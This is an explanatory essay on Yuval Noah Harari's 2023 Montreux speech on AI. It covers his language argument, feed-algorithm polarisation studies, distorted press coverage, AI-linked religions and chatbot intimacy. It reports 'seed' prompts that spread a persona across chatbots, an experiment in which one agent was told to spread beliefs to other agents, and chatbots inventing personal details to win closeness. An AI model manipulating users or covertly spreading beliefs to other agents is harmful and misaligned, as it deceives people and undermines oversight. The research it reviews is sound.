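# Yuval Noah Harari's 2023 Frontiers Forum speech on AI and the future of humanity

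## What Harari said in Montreux

Yuval Noah Harari is an Israeli historian at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem who trained as a medievalist and military historian. He became famous for *Sapiens*, a history of the human species published in Hebrew in 2011 and in English in 2014, and for later books about where technology may take humanity.

On 29 April 2023 Harari gave a speech on artificial intelligence at the Frontiers Forum, a conference that the scientific publisher Frontiers held in Montreux, Switzerland. The conference was mostly about the ecological crisis. The organiser's account, *Frontiers Forum Live 2023* (2023), describes net-zero carbon as the most urgent goal and names the conservationist Jane Goodall, the former UN secretary-general Ban Ki-moon and the former US vice-president Al Gore among the other keynote speakers. Harari connected AI to ecology in his opening minute by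 saying that the Earth's ecology had held only organic life for four billion years and that AI might soon add the first inorganic agents.

OpenAI had released ChatGPT five months before the speech. ChatGPT runs on a large language model, an AI system that developers train on huge quantities of human writing. Training adjusts a vast set of numbers inside the model until they capture which words tend to follow which others, and in what contexts. The model can then predict what should come next in a new piece of text, and by doing this repeatedly it produces sentences that nobody has written before. *Toward Cultural Interpretability* (Jones, Satran and Satyanarayan, 2024) points out that the patterns are too complex for people to read, so even specialists struggle to explain why a model gave a particular answer, a difficulty Harari emphasized.

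### The argument from language

Harari began *AI And The Future Of Humanity* (2023) with *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*, and explained why scholars had seldom taken such stories seriously. Science fiction usually assumes that AI must pass two milestones before it can endanger humanity. It must become conscious (the published transcript omits the sentence naming this milestone, but the rest of the speech makes it clear), and it must navigate the physical world at least as well as people do. Harari granted that AI was far from both. He saw no evidence that ChatGPT and similar tools had "even a shred of consciousness", and he noted that the date when self-driving cars would dominate the roads kept being postponed.

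Harari warned that AI could threaten civilisation without being conscious or able to move around the physical world. He said the new tools could write, draw, compose, code, fake voices, draft bills and find weak points in contracts, and were learning to form intimate relationships with people. He saw all of this as a single ability to handle language, in which he included images and sounds, and said AI was now better at it than the average human.

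Harari linked language to power through an argument familiar from *Sapiens*, that people create institutions by telling stories. Human rights, he said, came from stories and written laws, not from anyone's DNA, and gods and nations came about in the same way. More than 90% of the world's money exists only as electronic records, and its value rests on what bankers, finance ministers and cryptocurrency promoters tell everyone else about it. To show how powerful stories can be, he named Sam Bankman-Fried, Elizabeth Holmes and Bernie Madoff, who had created little of value but were "extremely capable storytellers". He therefore called language the operating system of civilisation and said that AI had just hacked it.

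Harari argued that AI differs from every earlier invention because it can come up with ideas, whereas a printing press or a radio can only spread them. He said it would mostly imitate the human works it had learned from for the first few years, then produce a culture of its own. He defines history as the interaction between biology (the need for food, the desire for sex) and culture (religions, laws). If AI took over the cultural side, that would end "the human-dominated part of what we call history", which is different from human extinction.

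He then argued that people never see reality directly, but through journalists' stories, friends' anecdotes, films and fairy tales, which until now had always come from other humans. He recalled older fears of being trapped in illusion. Descartes feared that a malicious demon was fabricating everything he saw and heard. Plato described prisoners in a cave who take shadows on a wall for the world. Hindu and Buddhist sages taught that people live inside Maya, a world of illusions, and even go to war over them. Harari warned that AI could draw a curtain of illusions over all of humanity without anyone noticing. Killer robots would be unnecessary, he said, since AI "can get humans to pull the trigger if it really needs to".

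After asking for a halt to the release of powerful new tools, and for a law making AI disclose that it is AI, Harari ended by inviting the audience to doubt who had written his speech. He told them that his story had probably changed their minds about something. He promised that he had written the words himself, with some human help, though AI had helped to make the images. Then he asked, "But can you be absolutely sure that this is the case?" He said they could have been sure a year earlier, when only a human mind could produce such a text. This is a fair demonstration of doubt about authorship, but a weaker one of AI's power to change minds, because the listeners also knew who Harari was and that the organisers had put him on the stage.

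### Questions from the audience

A philosopher in the hall asked Harari why he used the word "alien" for AI. She said "artificial" suggests that people are still in control, while "alien" suggests something foreign and perhaps alive. Harari replied that "artificial" had become wishful thinking, because AI increasingly learns and adapts by itself and its makers tell him they do not know what it can do. He did not mean that AI was evil. He left open whether it counts as a life form, remarking that plants and fungi live without consciousness. He thought AI might develop consciousness one day but did not need to.

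Harari is right that the models are opaque, as Jones and colleagues describe. But developers choose the data and the goal of training, and in 2023 a company could switch off its own servers, so his remark that "nobody knows how to pull the plug anymore" was rhetoric. The word "alien" also obscures the models' origin in human writing, which gives them human habits of speech and thought throughout.

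An online questioner asked whether artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at nearly all intellectual work, might already exist in secret. Harari thought it very unlikely. He said that nobody could contain such a system, and that the chaotic state of the world showed nobody had one. His conclusion was safe enough in 2023, but his reasoning assumes that such a system would quickly escape control and have visible effects.

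He would not say when it might arrive, but he said AI had just crawled out of the organic soup, like the first organisms four billion years ago, and its path to *Homo sapiens* "could be just 40 years". He meant that to sound startlingly short, but in late 2026 it looks long, because AI has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics and AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

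### Does command of language give power over institutions?

The most careful objection to the language premise comes from Jones and colleagues, who work in anthropology, science studies and computer science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They were responding to an essay Harari co-wrote a month before Montreux, which used much the same words as the speech. They accept that language and culture depend on each other, but reject the idea that the link is fixed, so that mastering the words brings mastery of the culture. In their view, people create meaning together as they talk, and often leave it unsettled, rather than finding it already contained in the words.

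Their evidence is one famous 2023 conversation between the journalist Kevin Roose and Sydney, the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine. Sydney told Roose that it loved him, and he wrote that this came out of nowhere. Jones and colleagues read the transcript turn by turn and disagree. Roose had repeatedly professed friendship, pressed for secrets and ignored the chatbot's questions about himself. After that, any speaker of American English would recognise a confession of love as a possible next move. Roose declined it, and Sydney reworked Roose's phrases into new ones. When he accused it of "love-bombing", it answered that it wanted to "love-learn" him. Eventually he gave up and left, without either of them having imposed a meaning on the other.

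This is good evidence that a chatbot needs some cooperation from its partner. But it is a single transcript with an unusually wary partner, and it does not show that the two sides contribute equally. A con artist also needs the victim's cooperation. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that skill in conversation can be used to manipulate, and they credit the models with a surprising amount of that skill. Their view of what AI can do with language is therefore closer to Harari's than to that of the linguists who dismissed ChatGPT, though they disagree with him about the consequences.

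Dialektika's *The Philosophical Misdiagnosis of AI by Yuval Noah Harari* replies to the version of the argument that Harari published in *The Economist* the day before the speech. It argues that he confuses the tool with the people who use it. ChatGPT produces nothing until somebody types a prompt, and a poor prompt gets a poor answer. For example, an early model given only "The sky is" replied "blue". The article argues that describing such a tool as "hacking" civilisation attributes intentions to it and excuses its makers.

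AI agents now work through long tasks from a single instruction, so the need for a prompt is a much weaker safeguard than it seemed. The charge that Harari credits AI with a conscience is also wrong, at least about the speech, in which he says several times that AI has no feelings. The point about responsibility is stronger. Companies decide what to build and when to release it, and a story about an alien mind can draw attention away from them. Harari did say during the questions that a few major corporations and governments were leading the work. But when he predicted who would become extremely powerful, he named AI, "or the people and companies that control the new AI oracles". He never said which of the two he meant, though the difference matters a great deal.

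An older criticism concerns his reliability. In July 2022, the neuroscientist Darshana Narayanan called him a "science populist" in her Current Affairs article *The Dangerous Populist Science of Yuval Noah Harari*, describing a gifted storyteller who sacrifices accuracy for drama and promotes false crises. She and her colleagues checked *Sapiens* and found errors, including claims that chimpanzees fight cheetahs, which live in other parts of Africa, and that monkeys have languages. She also quoted a 2017 book in which Harari judged that the age of helplessness before natural epidemics was "probably over". This record is a reason to check his facts, and he makes some confident claims in the speech without support, but it doesn't undermine his argument about language. Narayanan's own view of language is rather close to his, since she cites the philosopher Ernst Cassirer for the view that symbols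 gave human beings "a new dimension of reality" to live in. She also quotes the AI specialist François Chollet, who called the idea of algorithms gaining cognitive autonomy "stuff of science fiction" for the foreseeable future, though that assurance looks less secure than it did.

The best defense of Harari drops the word "hacked" and keeps the rest of his argument. Laws, contracts, accounts and scriptures are texts, and prophets and politicians with little force of their own have moved whole societies with words. An AI system that drafts a growing share of those texts would have influence whether or not it intended anything. Even if both sides shape every conversation, the same model may take part in many millions of them, which no human has ever done.

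This kind of influence still falls short of a "master key". A bank pays out only on an authorised instruction, however eloquent the request, and a court needs officers to enforce its rulings. Harari's own three storytellers illustrate the limit, because their stories brought in billions but their schemes collapsed when customers withdrew their money or laboratories tested the claims.

### Did social media algorithms polarise societies?

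Harari used social media as evidence that AI can already do damage through culture. The algorithms that choose and order posts were "very primitive", he said, and only selected what people had written. Yet they had been enough to increase polarisation all over the world, harm mental health and destabilise democracies. He said Americans could no longer agree on who had won the last election. During questions, he returned to social media to argue that AI can cause chaos without being general. The belief that these algorithms had done such harm was widespread in 2023. Narayanan states it as fact in her Current Affairs essay, despite her objections to Harari.

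The largest test was published in July 2023, three months after the speech. Academics had worked with researchers at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to run experiments on consenting users during the 2020 US election. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one, newest posts first, for a randomly chosen group. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023). People on the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content. After three months, their hostility towards the other party (affective polarisation) was no different from the control group's.

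*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) tested the effect of echo chambers directly. The experiment cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 Facebook users, from 53.7% of what they saw to 36.2%. None of eight measures of attitude changed, including affective polarisation and belief in false claims, and the sample was large enough to rule out effects beyond 0.12 standard deviations. Another experiment, which removed reshared posts, bears on Harari's own example because it had no detectable effect on whether people believed the election was legitimate, as Iyer (2023) reports in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (2025), from the same project, reports that removing political advertisements for 36,906 Facebook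 and 25,925 Instagram users over six weeks changed neither polarisation nor belief in the election's legitimacy.

These results do not clear the platforms. Meta helped to shape the questions, and the independent observer, whom Iyer quotes, judged that this limited the academics' independence, although he also called the studies rigorous. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, found that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's feed around the election to hold back false claims of voter fraud, so the control group did not get Facebook's usual algorithm. In their data, the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% in that period. This mainly undermines the finding that the algorithm showed people less untrustworthy material than a chronological feed did. It is unclear how much it affects the results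 on polarisation.

Later work showed a second difficulty. Taking an algorithm away from people who have used it for years may not undo its effects on them. In *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested switching the algorithm on and off, without the company's help. In the summer of 2023 they paid 4,965 American users of X, formerly Twitter, to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Among users who had been on the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm moved opinions to the right. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to share Republican priorities, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those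 activists after it was switched off.

So an algorithm can influence users even when switching it off has no detectable effect, as in 2020. X's algorithm moved some users' opinions without changing affective polarisation (dislike of the other party) in either direction, so its influence was not quite the kind Harari described.

Changing how much hostile material people see does change how hostile they feel. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) reports an experiment with 1,256 X users recruited before the 2024 election. A browser extension used a large language model to identify posts in their feeds that expressed partisan animosity or contempt for democratic rules. After three days of observation, the extension moved such posts down the feed for some users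 and added more of them for others. A week later, the first group felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the opposing party than its control group, on a scale from 0 to 100, and the second felt 2.5 degrees colder than its own control group. Both estimates have wide confidence intervals that come close to zero.

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested the method on Facebook, Reddit and X at once, using five alternative ranking algorithms with 9,386 users over six months. The two that worked best added news from reliable and varied outlets or moved constructive posts up and toxic ones down. Across all five, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by 1.5 degrees. Support for partisan violence, knowledge of the news and well-being did not change. Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform changed its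 ranking for everyone, because their extension did not work on phones and because politicians and journalists would adapt what they post.

Stray and colleagues estimate that the American gap has widened by about 0.6 degrees a year for four decades, or some 24 degrees in all. A better algorithm narrowed it by 1.5 degrees, about a sixteenth of that. The widening began long before any platform ranked posts, so feeds cannot have started it, though they may have added to it later. Small effects from feeds also don't settle what chatbots will do, in either direction, because choosing among other people's posts differs from writing and conversing.

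Almost all of this evidence is American, and it comes from individuals, whereas Harari's claim was about societies across the world. Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026), in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, argue that experiments on individuals can miss changes in the debate as a whole. They built a model of Italian Twitter from 2018 to 2022 that separates what the platform shows people from what people choose to retweet, then simulated switching everybody to a chronological feed. In every month, the simulated switch made the audiences of politicians and news outlets less segregated, meaning that the separate camps overlapped more. Simulated misinformation warnings, aimed at users' behaviour, left segregation essentially unchanged.

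The model's predictions correlate only moderately with real segregation (0.61) and tend to overstate it, and people in separate audiences do not necessarily hate each other. But the model gives reason to think that feeds can divide a public in ways that no survey of individual users would detect. The "enormous social and political chaos" Harari described would require a collective effect of this kind, far larger than any measured so far.

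## How the speech spread, and the claim about AI-written religions

Harari made much the same case in print in the weeks before Montreux. He signed an open letter, published on 22 March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Two days later *The New York Times* published *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, which he wrote with Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, the founders of the Center for Humane Technology. In the opening, which Lohre reproduces in *Living with Artificial Intelligence, Great read about our future*, they ask readers to imagine boarding a plane after half its engineers have warned of a 10% chance that it will crash. The comparison comes from a 2022 survey of more than 700 academics and researchers, half of whom put the chance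 that AI would wipe out or permanently disempower humanity at 10% or more.

Harari mentioned neither the plane nor the survey in the speech. He also asked for less than the letter's signatories, who wanted a pause in training. He told his Montreux audience that research could continue and only releases should stop.

*The Economist* published *Yuval Noah Harari argues that AI has hacked the operating system* on 28 April, the day before the speech, and the Israeli news site Ynet reprinted the essay in full as *AI has hacked the operating system of human civilization*. Many of its sentences reappear in the speech almost unchanged. The essay ends with a statement that a human generated the text, followed by "Or has it?", a joke Harari expanded into the ending of the speech. On stage he also added the remark about AI getting humans to pull the trigger, and predicted AI-written texts for "cults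 and religions", where the essay has only "cults".

People might find themselves living inside an alien intelligence's dreams "in the coming decades" according to the essay, but "soon" according to the speech. Harari is unlikely to have changed his mind in so short a time, and elsewhere in the speech he gave AI "a few years" to digest all of human culture. Such loose dating makes the larger prediction hard to test. He was more definite about AI-written scripture, which he said could arrive "very, very quickly".

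Harari's YouTube channel published the 41-minute video on 14 May. A mirror site listed 2.2 million plays in August 2024 and 2.3 million by November 2024, a large number for a conference talk. The total may include plays of a few seconds and repeat plays by the same person, and it leaves out copies on other channels. It also doesn't show whether viewers believed Harari or acted differently afterwards. One viewer posted a list of ten key points that GPT-4 had extracted from the video. Harari had warned in the speech about a similar reliance on an AI "oracle".

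The organiser's figure of more than 800 news outlets in 43 countries, given in *Frontiers Forum Live 2023*, is no better as a measure of Harari's reach because it covers the whole three-day conference, including Goodall, Gore and Ban.

### QAnon and the first headlines

The religion claim fills only a few sentences of the speech. Harari started with QAnon, an American conspiracy movement that formed around anonymous online posts by someone calling himself Q. Followers collected these "Q drops", revered them and interpreted them as sacred texts. (The speech transcript mistakenly has "reviewed" for "revered", the word used in the Economist essay.) As far as Harari knew, people had written all the drops and bots had only helped to spread them. He said a future cult might revere texts written by a non-human intelligence. Religions had always claimed a non-human author for their holy books, he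 said, and AI could make that claim true for the first time.

Harari's account of religious history is too simple. Christians have always acknowledged that several books of the New Testament are letters from Paul, and much of the Buddhist canon is presented as the teaching of a man. A believer would also reject the premise that no earlier scripture came from a god. Neither objection undermines the prediction, which requires only that an AI write texts and that people revere them.

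Newspapers picked out this passage within days. *The Times of Israel* reported that AI might inspire new cults, and the *Daily Mail* wrote that the world was on the verge of a faith founded on AI's own sacred texts. The Jewish Independent's *Yuval Noah Harari warns AI can create religious texts* (2023), published on 5 May, went further and reported that computers might instruct worshippers to kill. Harari had not said that in this passage or elsewhere, as his line about pulling the trigger comes much later in the speech and concerns storytelling in general. The article also quotes him as saying that religions credited their books to "unknown human intelligence", a mishearing of "a non-human intelligence" that reverses his point. The fact-checking site Snopes later published the same mistake.

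### The false "AI Bible" story

A much worse distortion followed in June, drawn from a different event. On 19 May, three weeks after Montreux, the journalist Pedro Pinto interviewed Harari in front of an audience in Lisbon. Harari repeated his contrast between AI and the printing press, this time with Gutenberg's Bible as the example, and said that AI "can even write a new Bible". He said every religion insists that its own book came from a superhuman intelligence and that humans wrote the other religions' books. "In a few years, there might be religions that are actually correct," he said, and asked the audience to think of one whose holy book came from an AI. He was joking that such a religion would be right about where its book came from, whatever the book taught.

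Harari's channel posted the Lisbon video on 6 June. Four days later Slay News, a site that describes itself as "alternative" media, claimed in a headline that the World Economic Forum (WEF) had called for AI to rewrite the Bible and create religions that were "actually correct". The WEF runs the annual Davos meeting and is a regular target of conspiracy theories. Slay News had presented Harari's prediction as a demand and wrongly called him a "top official" of the WEF. According to Summers (2023), in *Bonkers Bible claim twists author's words*, the site's only evidence for his position was a link to his biography on the WEF's website. The WEF had already explained, after an earlier rumour, that such a biography means only that a person has attended one of its events.

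Other sites copied the story. *WEF's Terrifying New Mission*, published by the conservative American site The Western Journal, took the quotations from Slay News and said that Harari had spoken them at a forum called "A.I. & The Future of Humanity". That was the title of his Montreux speech, but he had made the remarks in Lisbon.

Snopes rated the story false on 19 June but made the same error about the setting. It checked the Montreux speech, found nothing there about religions being "actually correct", and concluded that Harari had never said it, although he had said it in Lisbon. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2023) traced the words to the Lisbon interview the next day, and PolitiFact later did the same. On 29 June a Forum spokesman told *USA Today* that the organisation had never called for AI to rewrite the Bible and that Harari was neither its adviser nor its employee. The Western Journal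 retracted its article on 3 August, nearly two months after the story began, and apologised to Harari and to its readers.

### Spiralism

Harari's comparison with QAnon offers a reasonable way to test his prediction. A matching case would need a group of people who collect, revere and interpret a body of text that an AI wrote.

The first candidates for an AI-written religion were small and partly in jest. In 2024 an AI agent called Truth Terminal produced a religion of profanity and crude humour in a human-designed experiment, according to the Korea Daily's *AI creates a new religion on agent-only social platform*. Religion Watch's *Self-generated spirituality by AI* (2025) reports that in early 2025 the writer Ed Prideaux described devotees who believed that "quasi-autonomous mythological entities" lived inside large language models. Their religion had its own crypto token, which gave some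 people a financial reason to promote it.

Spiralism is a better match. The software engineer Adele Lopez described it in *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), after going through hundreds, possibly thousands, of Reddit accounts. She found almost no trace of it before January 2025 and a surge at the start of April. Users, mostly of OpenAI's GPT-4o model, reported that their chatbot had "awakened" as a being with a name and a mission. They introduced it on Reddit with a long manifesto in its voice about consciousness, recursion and "the Spiral", a symbol of unity and growth among AIs. Over the following months, many of these users posted more and more of their chatbot's writing, until they contributed almost nothing of their own.

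The believers also shared "seeds", short prompts intended to bring out a similar character in someone else's chatbot, and "spores", longer files from which a particular character could be restored. Lopez found that the few seeds she tried worked about half the time. Some believers posted manifestos, hoping AI companies would train the next generation of models on them.

Lopez thinks the AI characters largely invented Spiralism. Lucas Hansen of the AI education group CivAI gives users a larger role. In The Week's *Spiralism is the new cult AI users are falling into*, he describes people who "co-develop" the texts with the chatbot and then post them to recruit others. One of Lopez's own observations supports his view, since the few characters she found that opposed Spiralism seemed simply to mirror their users' opinions. The model therefore wrote most of the words, but people supplied the first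 prompt and chose what to keep and pass on. Lopez suspects that OpenAI's update to GPT-4o on 27 March set off the surge.

People do revere the results. In a welcome post quoted by Gizmodo, one Spiralist forum invites those for whom "language becomes ritual". Believers take titles such as Flamebearer, and one man described walking between realms and awakening others, according to Mindplex's *AI chatbots spark shared mystical beliefs online*. Most do not seem to be ill. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026) treats the Spiral communities as evidence of a milder shift in belief, which may even be welcome and probably becomes a clinical problem only for a minority.

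Unlike QAnon followers, who all argued over the same posts from one source, each Spiralist has a chatbot that writes new revelations on request. Lopez could not tell whether the believers shared a doctrine or only a set of favourite themes. Some never join a community. One user in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) built a deep relationship with a chatbot around a new form of mysticism that grew out of stories about cosmology. Harari had imagined AI mass-producing scriptures for cults, but he did not foresee that each believer might receive revelations from their own chatbot.

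Nobody has counted the Spiralists, and they are surely far fewer than the millions Harari ascribed to QAnon, but they have not disappeared. In August 2026, AInauten News' *AI bots started a religion* (2026) summarised a report in *The Verge* about a Reddit poster who called the Spiral a fundamental constant of reality and urged readers to spread the knowledge through books, scientific papers and music. Harari's prediction came true about two years after he made it, though on a small scale and with more human help than he suggested.

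### Crustafarianism

The other famous case looks more like what Harari described but is weaker evidence for it. Moltbook, a forum where only AI agents were supposed to post, opened on 28 January 2026. Within days, an agent called RenBot announced Crustafarianism, "a religion for agents who refuse to die by truncation". A language model can consider only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and loses whatever falls outside it. Crustafarian doctrine compares this loss to a lobster shedding its shell, and teaches agents to drop what is stale and keep what is true. New Humanist's *Artificial intelligence agents seem to have created their own religion, Crustafarianism* reports five tenets, three rituals and 32 verses, including "Praise the bug report". The religion's guiding text is the Book of Molt, according to Fortune (2026), and its creation story begins "In the beginning,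 there was a prompt". *Let There Be Claws* (2026), an analysis of the site's early posts, found several clusters of religious language, with keywords such as "eternal prompt" and "amen".

Humans may have been behind much of it. The site's database was open to anyone, so people could post as any agent. About 17,000 human accounts ran the 1.5 million agents that Moltbook advertised. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to use timing to distinguish human activity from agents acting on their own. The agents' software wakes them on a schedule, typically every four hours or more, so an agent left alone should post at regular intervals. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts by the average gap. If the gaps average four hours and typically vary by a little over an hour, the result is about 0.3, which suggests an agent running on its schedule. A result above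 1 suggests that a person stepped in.

Of the 9,838 accounts with enough posts to classify, 15.3% looked autonomous and 54.8% looked human-influenced. The account that published the first Crustafarian post ("63 Prophet seats remain") was in the irregular group. After a security breach took the site down for 44 hours and agents had to log in again, the share of posts about Crustafarianism fell from 0.51% to 0.18%.

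This makes human involvement likely without proving it. Li relies on the shutdown as the main check on the method but describes its aftermath in two incompatible ways. In one passage, the human-run accounts return first because somebody has to log each agent in again. In another, the scheduled agents return first because they don't need that help. Li also takes the absurd humour of the founding post as a sign of a human author, though language models can easily write that kind of humour. Timing also cannot identify who wrote the text, because a person may have the idea for a lobster religion and tell an agent to found it, while the agent writes every verse.

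The lack of a congregation is a more serious problem for the comparison with Harari's cults. The Church of Molt claims 1,061 adherents on its website, but nobody has documented a human community that reveres its texts, and the agents hardly behaved like a community themselves. When one agent commented on another's post, the second reciprocated about 1% of the time, compared with 20–30% in human social networks.

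AI agents can pass on a belief to one another under the right conditions. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) put six agents to work on a shared coding project and instructed one to spread a belief, which another model had refined over many rounds to make it catch on. In one run, the other agents adopted a love of whales, invented a whale conservation project and recorded it in their memory files. Harmful beliefs, such as AI supremacy over humans, spread less easily, and a short warning made agents almost immune.

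Whatever the belief, the refined instructions kept drifting towards the same vocabulary of consciousness, resonance, nodes, mirrors and echoes. The welcome post on the Spiralist forum, r/EchoSpiral, calls the forum a "resonance node" and describes a model that begins to act "like a mirror". This supports Lopez's view that the models supply much of Spiralism's language. Newer models may also have learned the vocabulary from the Spiralists, who were trying to plant it in the models' training data.

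### Davos, January 2026

Eight days before Moltbook opened, Harari returned to religion in a speech at the World Economic Forum (WEF) in Davos, extending what he had said in Montreux about new cults to the old religions. If religion is built from words, he argued in *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (WEF, 2026), AI will take it over, and Judaism, Christianity and Islam are especially exposed because they rest on books. He said that Judaism gives final authority to words in books, and that people have authority in it only because they learn those words. No human can read and remember every Jewish book, but an AI easily can. He asked what happens to such a religion "when the greatest expert on the holy book is an AI?"

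Harari himself conceded that people also have feelings that words cannot capture, and that every religion has known a tension between the spirit and the letter. He expected this to become a tension between humans and AIs. He also asked the leaders in the hall whether they would grant freedom of religion to an AI sect with millions of followers and to its "AI priests and missionaries". An article in The Conversation sensibly answers that AI-based religions should not be suppressed because of what they might do. It accepts that chatbots might urge followers to violence and that companies might exploit followers for data, and it recommends rules against both.

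The clip drew 1.2 million views within days, according to The Western Journal's *Christians Must Show Why AI Code Can Never Replace God's Creation*. This time the site reported Harari's words and the occasion correctly. The title of a Christian writer's reply, Graham's *The World Economic Forum in Davos says AI will replace Christianity*, repeats an old mistake by attributing one speaker's opinion to the World Economic Forum.

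A lecturer on AI and Judaism gives the fullest reply, in Public Discourse. He first strengthens Harari's argument by noting that a great scholar never had to remember every word, only to know where to look, but that AI also finds connections between sources and draws new conclusions from them. That brings it closer to the Jewish idea of the *gadol hador*, the greatest scholar of a generation. He concedes that AI may become the greatest textual expert in history, but denies that religion consists mainly of words, that mastering texts is enough to make an expert, and that authority goes to whoever has the most expertise. In Judaism the oral tradition matters more than the written one, and the Talmud repeatedly ranks the scholars' understanding of a text above its original meaning. Religious life also involves family, meals, a calendar and laws that people carry out.

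His point about oral tradition is weaker than it looks, because the Talmud and centuries of argument about it are now written down, and AI is good at interpreting texts. His point about authority is much stronger. Communities decide whose rulings bind them, and a congregation could use an AI every day to find sources without ever letting it rule on anything. Harari doesn't address that decision. But the reply is more convincing about established religions than about individuals. Spiralism had no law, calendar or scholars, and people still gave authority to a chatbot's words.

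## AI intimacy and political persuasion

Harari expected people's bonds with chatbots to affect much more than religion. He argued that a chatbot has no feelings of its own but only needs to inspire them in the person it talks to. The longer the two talk, the more it learns about that person and the better it can "hone its messages", but nobody can change a bot's political position by arguing with it. Whoever controls the chatbot can then use the person's attachment to sell a product or win a vote.

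Harari said AI could now mass-produce what he called fake intimacy for hundreds of millions of people. He expected the contest for attention on social media to be followed by one for intimacy, which he considered the most effective weapon in any political battle.

His argument could fail if people don't become attached to chatbots, if attachment doesn't make them easier to persuade, or if information about a person doesn't help a chatbot choose its arguments.

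### Blake Lemoine

Harari cited the Google engineer Blake Lemoine, who announced in June 2022 that LaMDA, a chatbot he was testing, had become sentient. Harari thought the claim "most probably false". He was more interested in the fact that Lemoine had risked and lost a lucrative job for a chatbot he believed he was protecting. Harari asked what else AI could make people do if it could make someone risk his job.

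Google said it dismissed Lemoine for breaking its confidentiality rules, after he published his conversations with LaMDA. This does little to weaken the example, because he broke the rules on LaMDA's behalf. He had also invited a lawyer to talk to it. The case shows that an intelligent adult can make a real sacrifice for a program, and that technical knowledge does not reliably prevent this.

Lemoine's case cannot show how often people react to a chatbot as he did. Google said at the time that hundreds of researchers and engineers had talked to LaMDA, and that it knew of nobody else who had reacted that way. Lemoine was a self-described priest who explained his belief in religious terms. Nobody had instructed LaMDA to win him over, so the case offers little evidence about whether a company or a campaign could steer such devotion towards a candidate.

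### Do people become attached?

Many people now talk to chatbots for company. *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025) reports a survey of 1,060 teenagers by Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that studies children and technology. It found that 72% had tried an AI companion (a chatbot designed or used for friendship, romance or emotional support) and that 52% used one at least a few times a month. Laine Perfas (2026) reports in *When lonely hearts turn to AI* that social use of chatbots was still growing rapidly in November 2026.

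*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) classified only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages as about relationships and personal reflection. But users were sending about 18 billion messages a week by then, so 1.9% comes to about 340 million a week.

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI studied how regular chatbot use affects people. They asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

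By the end, participants felt slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less with other people. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain both changes. Participants who talked to the chatbot longest each day ended up lonelier, less sociable and more dependent on it, even after accounting for their levels at the start. But participants chose how long to talk, and people who are growing lonelier may well talk more.

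The randomised comparisons fit Harari's account rather poorly. People told to discuss personal matters every day became slightly lonelier but less dependent than people who talked about whatever they liked, though they should have become the most dependent if intimate conversation breeds attachment. The expressive voice, designed to be emotionally engaging, produced less dependence than plain text for the same amount of use, but heavy use reduced the benefits of voice. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a companion report, reports that the people most dependent early in the trial improved more with the expressive voice than with text.

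However, four weeks at about five minutes a day only weakly resembles a relationship. Dependence was only 1.45 on a five-point scale after the first week, and 71.5% of participants had never used a companion app. Fang and colleagues note that people spend about four times as long with those apps as with ChatGPT.

People who had chosen their own chatbot could be far more attached to it. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, users protested that they had lost a friend, a partner or a favourite collaborator. The company restored the old model for paying customers within days. When it withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, it said that only 0.1% of users chose it each day. That is still hundreds of thousands of people, and some of them campaigned again under the slogan #keep4o.

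Some protesters just preferred the way GPT-4o wrote, but many others were grieving. In August, their attachment was strong enough to make OpenAI reverse its decision to withdraw the model. Harari had said that intimacy would sell products, and users' attachment to GPT-4o sold ChatGPT subscriptions.

Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) compared AI with human partners in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions, but only when labelled as human*. Their 492 participants exchanged written answers to personal questions with either a person or a language model. When the questions were emotional and participants believed that their partner was human, those paired with the AI felt closer to their partner than those paired with a person. The AI's answers included more personal details, all of them invented. Participants who were told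 that their partner was an AI felt less close and put less effort into their replies, although some closeness still formed.

This is good support for Harari's claim that a chatbot can inspire feelings it doesn't have, at least when it passes for a person. The drop when the chatbot is labeled as AI is less reassuring than it looks, because a label that matters in a first conversation may matter much less after a year of daily ones. Users of AI companions already know they are talking to an AI, as the GPT-4o protesters did.

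### Does knowing a person help a chatbot to persuade them?

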